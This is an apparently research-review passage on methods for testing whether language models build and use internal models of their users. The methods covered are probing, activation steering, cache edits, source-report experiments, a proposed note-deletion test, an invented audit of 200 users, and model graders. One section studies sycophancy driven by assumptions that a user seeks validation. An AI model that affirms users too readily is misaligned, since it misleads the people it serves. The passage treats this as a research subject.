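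One likely reason is that editing a single layer leaves the earlier layers intact, so when the model writes its answer, attention in those layers can still retrieve the original information from the user's message. Another is that many edits to the activations can change a decoder's output, but only some of them affect the model's behaviour.

A third decoder supports the second explanation. It read the keys and values at every layer, which are what a KV cache stores, and it identified attributes about as well as the others but could not steer the model. Later tokens have access to the user's message only through its keys and values, so some change to them must be able to produce any effect that the all-layer edit had. The method failed to find that change, so a failed edit can reflect the limits of the search more than the workings of the model.

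The researchers also changed the activations without using a decoder. They traced which neurons most influenced the model's belief about the user's country and selected 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. Strengthening the neurons for one country moved the model's answers towards that country. The readings of both residual decoders shifted the same way, even though neither had been trained on such edits. The single-layer decoder can therefore be useful for monitoring a belief, even though it works poorly for changing one.

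### Assumptions about what the user wants

A user model can include what someone wants from a conversation as well as who they are. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied whether such assumptions lead models to affirm users too readily. They asked models to score each user from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions, such as seeking validation, seeking information and being in the right. They then trained linear probes to predict these scores from the activations of two Llama models, averaged over the user's prompt. Finally, they added each probe's direction to the activations at strengths from −4 to 4.

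Strengthening assumptions such as "seeks validation" or "seeks emotional support" made the answers more validating, and weakening them had the opposite effect. Strengthening "seeks information" made the answers less validating. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce these opposite effects. Most of the rank correlations between steering strength and validation were above 0.89 for the first group of assumptions, so the effect was consistent, though these correlations don't measure its size. Steering made only a small difference to how readily the model accepted a user's questionable premises.

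In one case, the researchers expected that steering a model to assume the user wanted objectivity would make it less sycophantic, but its answers became more hedged and indirect. They suggest that less objective answers are more opinionated, and so more direct. A direction's label may be a poor guide to how steering along it changes behaviour.

Steering the assumptions reduced sycophancy about as much as steering sycophancy directly, but harmed answer quality less. Directions trained on sycophancy lowered a general quality score by over 50% in the worst case, compared with about 10% for the assumptions. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the assumptions help produce the behaviour, but acknowledge that an unidentified factor could be responsible, or that the directions may capture features of the language that go along with the assumptions. GPT-4o and Gemini supplied some of the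 labels, so the probes trained on those labels learned what another model inferred from the prompt. The probes did best when Llama 70B supplied the labels. Steering had only weak effects on factual questions, perhaps because changing the model's view of the user can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

The results don't show that the models had learned what a particular user wanted, because they may have been applying a general assumption about people who ask such questions. Only baselines and swapped notes could rule that out. In a survey about subtly validation-seeking messages, 94% of responses identified emotional support or reassurance as the goal when the message was for another person, but only 58% did when it was for an AI system. The models gave such messages high scores for validation-seeking, which is closer to what people expect from each other than to what they expect from AI.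 Some of the gap may be due to a slight difference in the survey questions, since one asked what "the asker" wanted and the other asked what the participant would expect.

### When the belief changes and the advice does not

An exploratory test in 2026 found that a model inferred very different things about two users but gave them almost the same advice. The tester wrote two conversations that never stated the user's income. One user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, while the other mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both then asked the same question about salary. The tester asked the model to estimate their incomes only afterwards.

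Gemini 3.1 Pro put the first user's income at roughly $800,000 to $1 million, about ten times its estimate of around $85,000 for the second. Its salary advice differed by only about 2%, at $147,500 for the first user and $145,000 for the second. Claude Opus 5 showed the same general pattern. GPT-5.6 declined to estimate an income but named Aspen and boarding school as clues.

The same tester had earlier steered three small open models towards higher socioeconomic status, which raised their salary recommendations by 141%. The frontier models may have behaved differently because of their additional training, but steering can also push a representation further than any conversation would. In less sensitive areas, the frontier models responded to cues. They recommended more romance novels when a book request had emojis and exclamation marks, and more science fiction and thrillers when it was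 blunt. The tester guesses that training has limited the use of such inferences where they would look like discrimination, without removing the inferences themselves. The tests were informal, and the emojis may have suggested a lighter mood as well as a female user.

Since the income question came last, Gemini may have formed its estimate only when asked. But even if it had held that belief all along, the result would be easy to misread. Appropriate pay depends mostly on the job, so a model that understood both users very well could reasonably give them the same figure. Asking for a holiday within their means would better test whether it uses what it has inferred about their incomes.

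Answers may also stay the same after an edit to the activations for other reasons. The edit may have used the wrong direction or layer, or the model may store the same information in several places, so that changing one copy has little effect. Later layers may recover the original belief from the unedited text. The edit may also lower the probability of the model's top answer, but not enough for another answer to replace it.

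Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by testing several kinds of request, including some where the attribute should clearly matter, and by measuring the probabilities of different answers. They should also show that the same type of edit works for another attribute in the same model. If the answers still don't change over many runs, they can conclude that this edit had no effect above a certain size on these requests. The model may still have a user model that it uses for other requests.

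## Tracing whether an answer was read, recalled or carried forward

Steering can show that a representation of the user affects an answer, but not where the information in it came from. Take the novelist who dislikes noise, and suppose the stored notes mention the dislike too. When the novelist asks for a place to eat and the assistant suggests somewhere quiet, three different events could have produced the sentence:

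- The model *read* the note as it wrote the answer. Attention took the information directly from the note's tokens.
- The model *recalled* the novelist's published complaints from its weights. For an unknown user, the weights can supply only general assumptions.
- The model *carried forward* a state it had formed when it processed the note several turns earlier. Attention took the information from later tokens, whose keys and values already reflected the note.

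Attention's output is a sum over earlier tokens, so reading and carrying forward are separate parts of it. Leaving out any text before the notes:

oₜ = Σ (*j* in the notes) αₜⱼvⱼ + Σ (*j* after the notes) αₜⱼvⱼ

A passage can keep influencing a model through the second sum after its own entries are gone from the KV cache, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *KVEraser*. Removing the notes before the model reads them prevents both reading and carrying forward, so experiments that remove or swap notes can't show which one produced the answer.

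### Telling reading from recall

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to detect whether a model had read an answer or recalled it. They needed examples with a known source, so they built a dataset, AttriWiki, in which only one source is available at a time:

1. They sampled 20,000 Wikipedia pages and had a language model pick up to three names from each passage.
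2. They tested with three kinds of prompt whether the model under study could supply the name without the passage. One success was enough to count the name as known.
3. If the model knew the name, they removed every mention of it from the passage, so the answer had to come from memory. If the model didn't know it, they left it in and removed a different name, so the answer had to come from the passage.
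4. They added a cue such as "The [description] is called …" and saved the model's activations as it completed the sentence.

This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A linear probe that combined all the layers had a macro-F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer, and the probes reached 0.96 at the last token of the name. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.67. For Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe at the first token closed about three quarters of the gap between the text-only score and a perfect score.

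The floor may be too low, though, because the text classifiers were given the passage but not the answer. A program given both could sort nearly all the examples by checking whether the answer appears in the passage, since the researchers constructed them that way. A probe might detect the same match between the answer and earlier text, and its result would then reflect the input, not how the model used it.

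Brink and colleagues paired questions the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages. The probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory, so it doesn't just react to the presence of a passage. When they used unrelated passages that happened to contain the answer, the linear probe's score fell to 0.72 and a small neural network's fell to 0.54, close to guessing. The match between answer and passage therefore explains part of the linear probe's success, and perhaps most of the network's. When both memory and a relevant passage could supply the answer, the probe attributed 87% of answers to the passage. These cases have no independent label, so the figure could reflect the models' reliance on passages or a bias in the probe.

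The novelist's request belongs to this last group, since the notes and the weights both contain the dislike of noise. *Cited but Unused* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that any detector can separate the sources once both are present. There, signals measured with the supporting passage in the context were indistinguishable from chance in five of six models and worse than chance in the sixth. A supporting passage changes little when a model is already confident of a claim, so a memorised claim and one taken from the passage look alike. Asking again without the passage was more informative, as the models still produced 33% to 84% of the claims they had memorised, compared with 10% to 60% of those that came from the context. AttriWiki doesn't settle the question, because its training examples never offer both sources. Running the novelist's request under the same name with the notes removed is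 therefore a better test than a probe reading taken with the notes in place.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, build the comparison with and without a passage into the measurement. At each layer ℓ they take the last token's activations with the passage (*h*ᶜ) and without it (*h*⁰), and measure the difference along a direction *v*:

sℓ = (*h*ᶜℓ − *h*⁰ℓ) · *v*ℓ

The study used 250 short Wikipedia passages, half of them old enough that the models had probably trained on them and half more recent. A simple classifier could tell the older passages from the recent ones in nine models, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.95. Measures based on how probable the model found the text reached only 0.55 to 0.60. Restricting the comparison to passages on similar topics changed the results by at most 0.06 in the three models tested.

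Yu and colleagues say their method finds average differences between two groups of passages and cannot certify the source of any one answer. A model can read a passage even if it trained on it, and can recall similar text when the passage is new to it. The grouping is also uncertain, because the recent passages date from February 2018 onward and the models, released in 2024, may have trained on many of them too. On another benchmark, where the two groups came from different kinds of source, the method did no better than chance. Applied to an assistant, it might show that models process notes about public figures differently from notes about unknown people, but it would not show whether the novelist's quiet restaurant came from the note.

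### What tips a model towards one source

When a model's sources disagree, its answer shows which one it used. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and counted how often each model answered from memory (Warsaw) or from the context (London). Most of the tests used capitals, with over 47,000 combinations of country and false capital.

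| What changed | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|
| Larger model | More from memory, with a rank correlation of 0.53 across all models and large differences between families |
| More frequently mentioned country | More from memory in 17 of the 31 models, but no effect in Qwen3 32B |
| Training after the base model | Answers from memory rose by 21 points for Ministral 3 Instruct and fell by 13 for Qwen3 |
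| Wording of the question | Answers from memory changed by up to 95 points within one model |
| Fluent passage elaborating the false claim | More from context in every model, by a median of 19 points |
| Unrelated prose between claim and question | Between 64 points more and 39 points fewer from context, depending on the model |
| False claim stated twice | 85–97% from context in every model of the Pythia family |

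The wording of a request can change the result when an assistant is tested with a false note about a user it recognises. Qwen3 14B never answered from memory in the standard format, but it did so 95% of the time when an unfinished sentence starting with "Of course" replaced the question and the false claim stayed the same. If an assistant follows a note saying that the novelist loves crowded bars, this may only mean that the request's wording favoured the context. Several wordings are therefore needed, and the false note should appear as often as the true one did. The prompts in this study had no chat formatting and the largest model had 32 billion parameters, so a commercial assistant may be less sensitive to wording.

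### Asking the model where its answer came from

A user would more naturally ask the assistant how it knew. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied how models produce such a *source report*, a statement of whether an answer came from the supplied text or from what the model already knew. They tested three explanations: the model rereads the document, it checks whether the answer fits its own knowledge, or it uses a state left in the cache from when it answered.

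They started with 155 candidate facts about things like capitals, chemical symbols and the authors of books. For each fact they wrote seven one-sentence documents of four types:

| Type of document | Example | Expected answer | Expected report |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | A sentence naming Paris as France's capital | Paris | Context |
| False | The same sentence with Tokyo in place of Paris | Tokyo | Context |
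| Irrelevant | A true sentence about Canada's capital | Paris | Knowledge |
| Neutral | A sentence about melting snow | Paris | Knowledge |

All the documents for a fact had the same number of tokens, so the researchers could move cache entries from one run to another without changing their position. They told the four models (two OLMo and two Qwen3, with 7 to 32 billion parameters) to use a relevant document even if it contradicted what they had learned in training. The researchers edited the cache after the model had answered but before asking it about the source, so a change in the reported source couldn't be due to a changed answer.

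After a model had read, for example, that the capital of France is Tokyo and answered "Tokyo", the researchers either deleted the document's cache entries or replaced them with those of the sentence about Canada. None of the four models changed its reports. The reports also stayed the same when a model had answered "Paris" from memory and the researchers then gave it a document saying that the capital is Paris. The models could quote the replacement documents, so the new text was available to them. Rereading the document therefore can't by itself explain the reports.

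The researchers then left the document unchanged and replaced the cache entries of the question and answer with those from another run that had the same question and answer. For example, both runs answered "Paris", but one had the true document and the other a neutral sentence. After the transplant, every report matched that of the run the entries came from, in both directions and in all four models. Entries from a run with the same type of document didn't change the reports. The answer and the document were the same before and after, so a judgement of whether the answer fits the model's knowledge can't fully explain the reports either. With longer paragraphs from Wikipedia, at least 98.4% of reports stayed the same after changes to the document, and 97.2% to 100% matched the source run after the transplant.

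The state had a fairly simple form in the two smaller models. Afendulev and colleagues averaged the difference between the cached values of runs with supporting and irrelevant documents, then added or subtracted three times that average. This reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports, while random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. When they transplanted the whole question-and-answer cache but restored the recipient's original component along the fitted directions in the keys and values, hardly any reports changed. Transplanting only the components along those directions changed nearly all reports. Applying the value directions while the model was still answering made the answer itself switch source in 51% to 85% of cases, against the instructions in the prompt.

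It is less clear what the state records. In three of the four models, transplanting only the question's entries changed 75% to 100% of reports, while transplanting only the answer's entries changed at most 3%. The model processed the question before it wrote any of the answer, so a large part of the state can't be a record of how the answer was produced. That part may record that a relevant document was available, or that the model was going to use it, and the researchers leave both possibilities open.

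### How far to trust a source report

These results suggest that when an assistant replies "you mentioned it in an earlier chat", it has not gone back to check. The reply probably depends on a state that formed while the assistant was handling the original request. This has some value, because the reply could carry information about that earlier computation. But if the user deletes the note and asks again, an unchanged reply is not evidence that another copy of the note exists. If the product instead rewrites the notes between the answer and the question about its source, the service has to recompute the cache for everything after the change, and the reply would probably reflect how the old answer fits with the new notes.

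Afendulev and colleagues analysed only runs in which the answer and the report were the expected ones, so "100%" describes how often an edit changed a report, not how accurate source reports are in general. In most conditions, 92% to 100% of runs met this requirement, which suggests that the reports were sensible in these simple cases. But when the document was true, the expected report was "context" even though the model already knew the fact, and nobody knows which source it used. The researchers also used a single wording and two possible replies, whereas an assistant would have to choose between a note, an inference from several notes, a general assumption and something it knew about a famous person. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), a behavioural study of six Gemma 3 and Llama models, suggests that making models larger is not enough by itself to improve this kind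 of self-knowledge.

For now, a source report is most useful as a lead. If the assistant names a note, the researcher can look for it in the recorded input, remove it and run the request again.

### Information that outlasts its source

The transplants show that a model can carry forward a sense of where an answer came from, and other experiments show that it can also carry forward the information itself. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) gave five models a secret code followed by several hundred tokens of filler, and kept only the most recent 512 tokens in the cache. By the time the model had to pick the code from four options, the code's entries were no longer in the cache, but the model had processed the remaining text while they were still there. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. Just after the code became inaccessible, the smallest Qwen2.5 model scored 32%, Llama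 3.1 8B 82% and Muse Glimmer 30B 100%. In a variant with a longer introduction to the code, Llama's accuracy fell from 79% to 56% when the code was eight tokens further back, while Glimmer's barely changed. In the two most accurate models, Glimmer and Mistral 7B, some or all layers attend only to recent text, so they may have learned to pass information along.

*Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested connections between facts rather than the copying of a single item such as a code. One history says that Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, and later changes the creator to Andrew Stanton of Pixar. The researchers hid the cache entries of the original statement about the creator and asked who employed the creator according to the earlier records. Qwen3 32B answered 82% of such questions correctly. When they also recomputed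 the later text without the hidden statement, accuracy fell to 45%. The company's name was still in the text, but the model had lost the cached state that helped connect it to the question. Across three models, recomputing the later text lowered accuracy by 20 to 41 percentage points.

This also explains why telling a model to disregard something it has read works badly. Li and colleagues tested this instruction on numbers planted in long texts, and also tried deleting the unwanted entries from the cache, but neither method was reliable. Recomputing everything after the deleted passage was reliable, because it produces the state the model would have had without reading the passage.

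### A proposed test for user notes

These experiments used encyclopedic facts, invented codes and artificial records, not information about private users, and the dialogues in the source-report experiment were under 300 tokens long. A model can look up a fact with one correct answer, such as a country's capital, but it has to infer a user's taste for quiet places from indirect evidence. The proposed experiment below would test whether a model carries forward that kind of knowledge, and nobody appears to have run it on user notes.

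1. Give an open model notes that contain only the user's own statements, such as the ones about the office, the earplugs and the concert. None should mention restaurants or a preference for quiet.
2. Add several turns on unrelated subjects. The researcher writes both sides of these turns in advance and uses the same words for every user, since a reply that mentioned the earplugs would put the evidence back into the text.
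3. Delete the notes' entries from the cache and keep everything the model computed after them.
4. Ask for a place to eat on Friday, and repeat the whole procedure many times and with many users.

| Version | Notes' entries | Later turns' entries | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything kept | Present | Formed with the notes | Normal behaviour |
| Notes deleted | Deleted | Formed with the notes | What the model carried forward |
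| Turns recomputed | Deleted | Formed without the notes | The baseline, with nothing left about the user |
| Reading only | Present | Formed without the notes | What the model can do by reading the notes now |
| Another user's turns | Deleted | Formed with another user's notes | Whether the answer follows the state |
| Neutral text deleted | Present | Formed with the notes | Damage from deleting an equally long passage |

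The share of the notes' effect that survives their deletion is then:

share carried forward = (notes deleted − turns recomputed) / (everything kept − turns recomputed)

For example, if the model recommends a quiet restaurant in 75% of answers with everything kept, 67% with the notes deleted and 55% with the turns recomputed (invented figures), the share is (67 − 55)/(75 − 55) = 12/20, or 60%.

Some technical choices could spoil the result. Models often attend heavily to the first few tokens of the input, and removing those can disrupt them, so the notes should come after a fixed opening. Deleting cache entries should not change the positions of the remaining tokens. The model should also use ordinary attention in every layer. Zhou and colleagues note that one of their models, Qwen3.8 27B, has other layers that keep a running state, and hiding cache entries does not remove a passage from that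 state.

If the answers stay personal after the deletion, return to the baseline when the researcher recomputes the turns, and follow the other user's preference when that user's turns are inserted, the model has carried forward something about the user. This could be the text of the notes rather than a conclusion about the person. To check, the researcher can ask the model to repeat the notes after the deletion. If it can recite the line about earplugs, it has kept a copy of the text. If it can't recite the notes but still suggests a quiet restaurant and a hotel room away from the lift, it has something closer to a user model.

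If the answers fall to the baseline as soon as the notes are deleted, the model needed to reread the notes. It could still have a user model, because it may combine the clues only when a request makes them relevant. Another version of the test could ask for a hotel room before the deletion and a restaurant afterwards, with the same hotel answer text for every user. If the restaurant suggestions stay personal only in this version, the first request led the model to form a state that it later reused.

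If the answers are still personal after the turns have been recomputed, information about the user must be reaching the model by another route, such as the wording of the turns or a recognisable name, and the experiment needs fixing. If deleting neutral text causes as large a drop as deleting the notes, the drop reflects damage to the cache. A result between the extremes is quite likely, given how much the models differed in retrieving the secret code. The researcher should then vary the number of turns to see whether the carried-forward part fades over a conversation.

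### Why the state normally ends with the session

Even a model that did well on this test would normally lose the state when the conversation ended. *MAPLE* (2026), which proposes a design for assistants with memory, describes hidden states and KV caches as efficient to use but typically gone once the session is over. One reason is their size. From the dimensions that Afendulev and colleagues give for Qwen3 8B, at two bytes per number, each token takes up about 147 kilobytes of cache:

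36 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 147,456 bytes

A conversation of 10,000 tokens therefore needs about 1.5 gigabytes, while its text would fit in tens of kilobytes. Storing notes for the model to reread takes much less space.

Services keep some caches for a time. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes prompt caching, in which a service reuses the stored entries of a matching earlier prompt instead of processing the text again. The match normally has to be exact from the first token, so a different date at the top prevents it. The same text and weights produce the same entries, so reuse saves time without giving the model any knowledge that its input lacks.

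That changes if a service reuses entries with different text before them. Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026), in *KV-Repurpose*, built a system that does this for documents that many requests share. They warn that if a user's text comes before a document, it can influence the document's entries and leak into later requests. Their system therefore computes each document's entries in a separate request that contains nothing about the user. If an assistant saved the entries for its later turns and reloaded them without the notes, its answers could draw on information about a user that appears nowhere in its current text, and a complete record of that text would not explain them. *Memory as a cache* (2026) proposes a different architecture, in which the model encodes each block of text independently. Deleting a block leaves exactly the memory that would exist if the model had never encoded it,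 so the proposed test should show that the stored turns carry nothing forward from the notes.

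## Combining the tests into a verdict

Each test described so far rules out only some explanations of an assistant's apparent knowledge of a user. To reach a verdict, a researcher has to run several tests on the same people and decide in advance what each pattern of results would mean. The audit below, including all its scores, is an invented example.

### An audit of 200 users

Two hundred people let a researcher use the stored notes from their assistant. Before seeing any suggestion from the assistant, each person answers five questions with four options each, such as which restaurant they would choose on Friday. The researcher gives the same questions to an open model and counts how often it picks the same option as the user. Since the users supply the correct answers, nobody has to judge whether a suggestion sounds like them.

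The researcher replaces all names and account details with invented ones, so the model can't recognise anyone. When removing the notes on a question's topic, the researcher replaces them with neutral text. The researcher has to explain in the consent form that the model will also receive each person's notes while answering someone else's questions.

| What the model receives besides the question | Score | Gain over the row above |
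|---|---|---|
| No notes | 0.42 | |
| Another user's notes | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| The user's notes on other topics | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| All the user's notes | 0.63 | 0.08 |

The notes raise the score by 0.21. Of this, 0.02 comes from having anyone's notes at all, 0.11 from knowledge of the person that carries across topics, and 0.08 from directly relevant notes, which the model could have copied.

People don't always give the same answer twice, so a perfect score is not a realistic target. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes models that received a large part of a person's more than 500 survey answers and predicted others with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. If the 200 users repeat 80% of their choices two weeks later, the notes have closed 55% (0.21/0.38) of the gap between the no-notes score and 80%.

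The repeat rate isn't a strict upper limit, though. Someone who chooses between two options and picks their usual one 90% of the time will agree with their earlier answer only 82% of the time, but a model that always predicted the usual option would be right 90% of the time.

### The split depends on the order

The table adds the notes on other topics before the directly relevant ones. Suppose the researcher also tests the model with only the relevant notes and it scores 0.60. Adding the relevant notes first gives them a gain of 0.16 and lowers the cross-topic gain from 0.11 to 0.03, even though the model is the same.

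*Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) gives an extreme case from finance, in which whichever of two features comes first gets all the credit. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) recommends using the Shapley value for such cases. The Shapley value would assign 0.07 to the notes on other topics and 0.12 to the relevant ones.

The average divides credit more fairly, but it doesn't isolate what the model can work out when no note covers the topic. The 0.11 measures that ability, which is the one that matters for a user model. The 0.03 measures what the other notes add once the model has a relevant note to copy. A report should give both figures and state the order used for each.

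### How much a stranger's notes can rule out

Another user's notes differ from the user's own in subject as well as ownership. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They trained a small add-on that compressed six of a user's earlier news articles for a frozen model, which then sorted a new article into one of 15 categories.

| History supplied | Accuracy |
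|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other people's articles, matched on category and similar in wording | 78.4% |
| None, with an add-on trained to work without a history | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, with the add-on trained on users' own histories | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

The add-on scored 10.1 points higher with the user's own history than with a random one, and 2.3 points higher than a system built to work without a history. About half of the 10.1-point gap was harm done by the wrong history, because the same add-on scored 5.3 points higher with no history than with a random one. The category labels alone, without any article text, reproduced 86% of the gap.

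In the invented audit, a stranger's notes raised the score slightly, so they did no visible harm. The researcher should still add a run with notes from a similar user, matched on traits such as age, city and occupation. If the score with those notes is 0.50, only 0.05 of the 0.11 difference is specific to the individual.

The other 0.06 could still have come from a user model. A good model should pick the same restaurant for two people who both hate noise, so a similar user's notes will often support the right answer. The comparison shows how specific the knowledge is, but not whether the model inferred it.

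Swaps also don't show whether personal information is worth using. *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (2026) separates two comparisons for recommender systems, one between the right user's settings and another user's, and one between the right user's settings and the best single setting for everyone. A system can do better with the right user's settings than with another user's, but no better than with the single setting. The audit's equivalent of the single setting would be always naming the most common choice among the other users. If that scored 0.50, the notes would have gained 0.13 rather than 0.21.

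### How certain the figures are

For every user, the researcher subtracts the share of correct answers in one condition from the share in the next. If these 200 differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of their average is:

SE = 0.4 / √200 = 0.028

A 95% interval extends about 0.055 on either side of the estimate. The gain of 0.11 has an interval of 0.05 to 0.17, so it is clearly above zero. The interval for 0.08 is 0.02 to 0.14. The interval for 0.02 is −0.04 to 0.08, which is consistent with a small harm, no effect, or a gain as large as that from the relevant notes. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.02, the researcher would need about 3,100 users.

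A standard deviation of 0.4 is plausible. Romanova and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.32 to 0.35 for the difference between a user's own history and a random one, with about five test items per user. Most of that was noise, since the standard deviation was still 0.29 to 0.32 when they redrew each user's results at random from the whole group's. More questions per user would therefore make the audit more precise.

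With so few questions, the audit also can't show which users the assistant models well. In the same data, a tenth of the users accounted for about half of the total effect, but the randomly redrawn data were almost equally concentrated. The concentration therefore isn't good evidence that personalisation worked for only a small minority.

The audit's 1,000 questions are not independent observations, because a model that misjudges someone will tend to get several of that person's questions wrong. If the differences on single questions had a standard deviation of 0.6, treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.019, a third too small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a real test where accounting for groups of related questions made the standard error three times as large.

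To avoid this mistake, the researcher resamples by user:

1. Draw 200 users at random from the 200, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all of each drawn user's questions, in all four conditions.
3. Recalculate the three gains.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of each gain.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole groups in this way. Running each question several times also reduces the variance. In an example of Miller's, a second run cuts it by a third, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest depends on which questions are in the test. The researcher should average the runs for each question before doing anything else.

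The researcher should fix the comparisons before seeing any results, because trying another prompt takes so little effort. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether models' numerical estimates drift towards an irrelevant number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 reasonable versions of the experiment, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Vaccaro recommends registering the exact model version, the full prompts, the main outcome, the rules for excluding answers, and the grader's version and instructions, along with what the researcher tried in pilot runs.

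The audit's plan would specify the comparison with the 0.11 gain as the main one and correct for testing three gains at once. Under Holm's method, which sets the strictest threshold for the smallest p-value, the gains of 0.11 and 0.08 are still significant and the gain of 0.02 is not.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds two precautions, which are to run the same condition twice to check that it shows no difference, and to state in advance how small an effect would count as none. If the researcher had chosen 0.03 as that threshold, they could not have concluded from the audit that a stranger's notes have no effect, because the interval extends well beyond 0.03.

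### From results to conclusions

The 0.11 shows that the model used this user's notes on other topics. But the model may have just copied a single fact, such as a home city or a budget, that helped with many questions. The researcher needs evidence from inside the model before attributing the 0.11 to a user model.

Suppose a probe predicts the users' tastes better than the wording of the notes allows. The researcher then gives the model the notes on other topics but replaces its representation of the user with one formed from a stranger's notes. The score falls from 0.55 to 0.48, while an equally large change to an unrelated representation leaves it at 0.55. About 0.07 of the 0.11 cross-topic gain therefore depended on the user representation. If tests with groups of notes also show that the model combined several cues, the verdict is a mixture: a user model accounts for roughly 0.07, look-up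 could account for the 0.08 from relevant notes, and the remaining 0.04 came from some other process.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Only notes on the topic raise the score; notes on other topics do no better than a stranger's | Look-up | Reword the notes |
| The score is as high without notes as with them | General assumptions | Test users with unusual tastes |
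| The score falls when an invented name replaces the real one and the notes stay the same | Recognition | Try an invented person with the same job |
| Notes on other topics beat a stranger's, several help only in combination, a probe beats the wording, and replacing the representation removes the gain | User model | Repeat with new topics and new evidence |
| Replacing the representation removes only part of the gain | Mixture | Estimate each part, with its interval |
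| The interval includes both zero and a gain that would matter | Undecided | Add users or questions |
| A probe reads a trait well, but steering along its direction has no effect | Undecided: the information is there, but nothing shows that the model uses it | Try other layers and requests; show that the edit works for another trait |
| A probe reads a trait poorly, but an edit changes the answers as predicted | The model probably uses information that the probe missed | Compare with edits to unrelated traits |
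| Steering changes the answers, but swapping the notes does not | General assumptions: the representation matters, but the notes don't set it | Check that the notes contain evidence of the trait |

Average scores can hide a model's reliance on general assumptions. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could fill in personality questionnaires as particular people would. A model that gives everybody a typical score will be roughly right for most people, so low average error was not evidence that the models could predict individuals' answers. The study therefore looked separately at people with unusually high or low traits. Only a few combinations of model and trait showed clear individual knowledge, and GPT-4's results were the most convincing.

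When a probe performs well but an edit fails to change the model's behaviour, the behaviour should count for more. In an experiment on true and false statements, Tiwari and colleagues removed the features that only the probe relied on. This shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the features the probe and the model shared, but it changed far fewer of the model's answers. A researcher who checked the edit only with the probe would have thought it had worked.

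The direction of a change matters too. Removing 16 shared features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", without making the model more accurate. General damage would probably have produced changes in both directions.

### Who grades the answers

An audit that uses multiple-choice questions doesn't need a grader. But assistants mostly write open answers, so a grader has to judge which answer suits the user. Researchers often use another language model as the grader.

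*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) compared such graders with the users. Its 87 participants supplied questions from their ChatGPT histories and built memory profiles from those histories and recent events. For each question, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer with nine of the person's memories and one without. The participants then chose between the two answers without knowing which one used the memories.

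When the model's instructions were to use memories where relevant, participants preferred the memory-based answer in 38.7% of cases and the other answer in 41.9%. When the instructions encouraged it to use memories whenever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The next table covers the 291 pairs where participants had a strong preference.

| Who chose | Share choosing the memory-based answer |
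|---|---|
| The participants | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.2, shown the memories | 67.2% |
| Skywork, a model trained to score answers, shown the memories | 81.1% |
| Skywork, not shown the memories | 19.6% |

Skywork scored the same answers both times, so its preference depended on whether it could see the memories. GPT-5.2 matched the participants' choices about 58% of the time, compared with 55% for always choosing the answer without memory.

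Participants weren't fully consistent either. When ten of them repeated 75 judgements three days later, they favoured the same answer 68% of the time. Random inconsistency would pull their share of memory-based choices towards 50%, so it couldn't turn a true preference for memory into a share below 50%. However, the results don't describe everyday use, because the researchers selected the pairs in which memory made the largest difference and told participants that the answers differed in their use of memory.

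Other work supports this. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) reports that people judged personalised answers to be no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while model graders gave the personalised answers inflated scores. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four model graders could predict users' satisfaction with parts of a personalised research report. The graders did no better than always guessing the most common verdict.

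Some checks on model graders have come out well, but they didn't test whether a grader can judge what the user would like. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) hid from a grader which answer had used memory, and 95% of the grader's verdicts stayed the same, while the rest showed no bias in either direction. That grader was deciding whether an answer acted on a known preference. Feng and colleagues found close agreement between GPT-4.1 and two human annotators, but the annotators were following the same written guidelines and were not the users concerned, so GPT-4.1 could have applied the guidelines reliably and still misjudged what those users would like.

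The swap test also works on graders. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) kept pairs of answers fixed and changed only what the grader knew about the user. The grader preferred the unpersonalised answer 62.5% of the time without a profile and 54.8% with the user's profile. A scrambled profile removed only 57% of that shift, so about 3 points of it appeared even though the profile was wrong. Their best grader, trained on users' real choices between answers, agreed with such choices 77% of the time without a profile and 82% with one. General-purpose models without a profile agreed at most 65% of the time.

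### When personal detail looks like understanding

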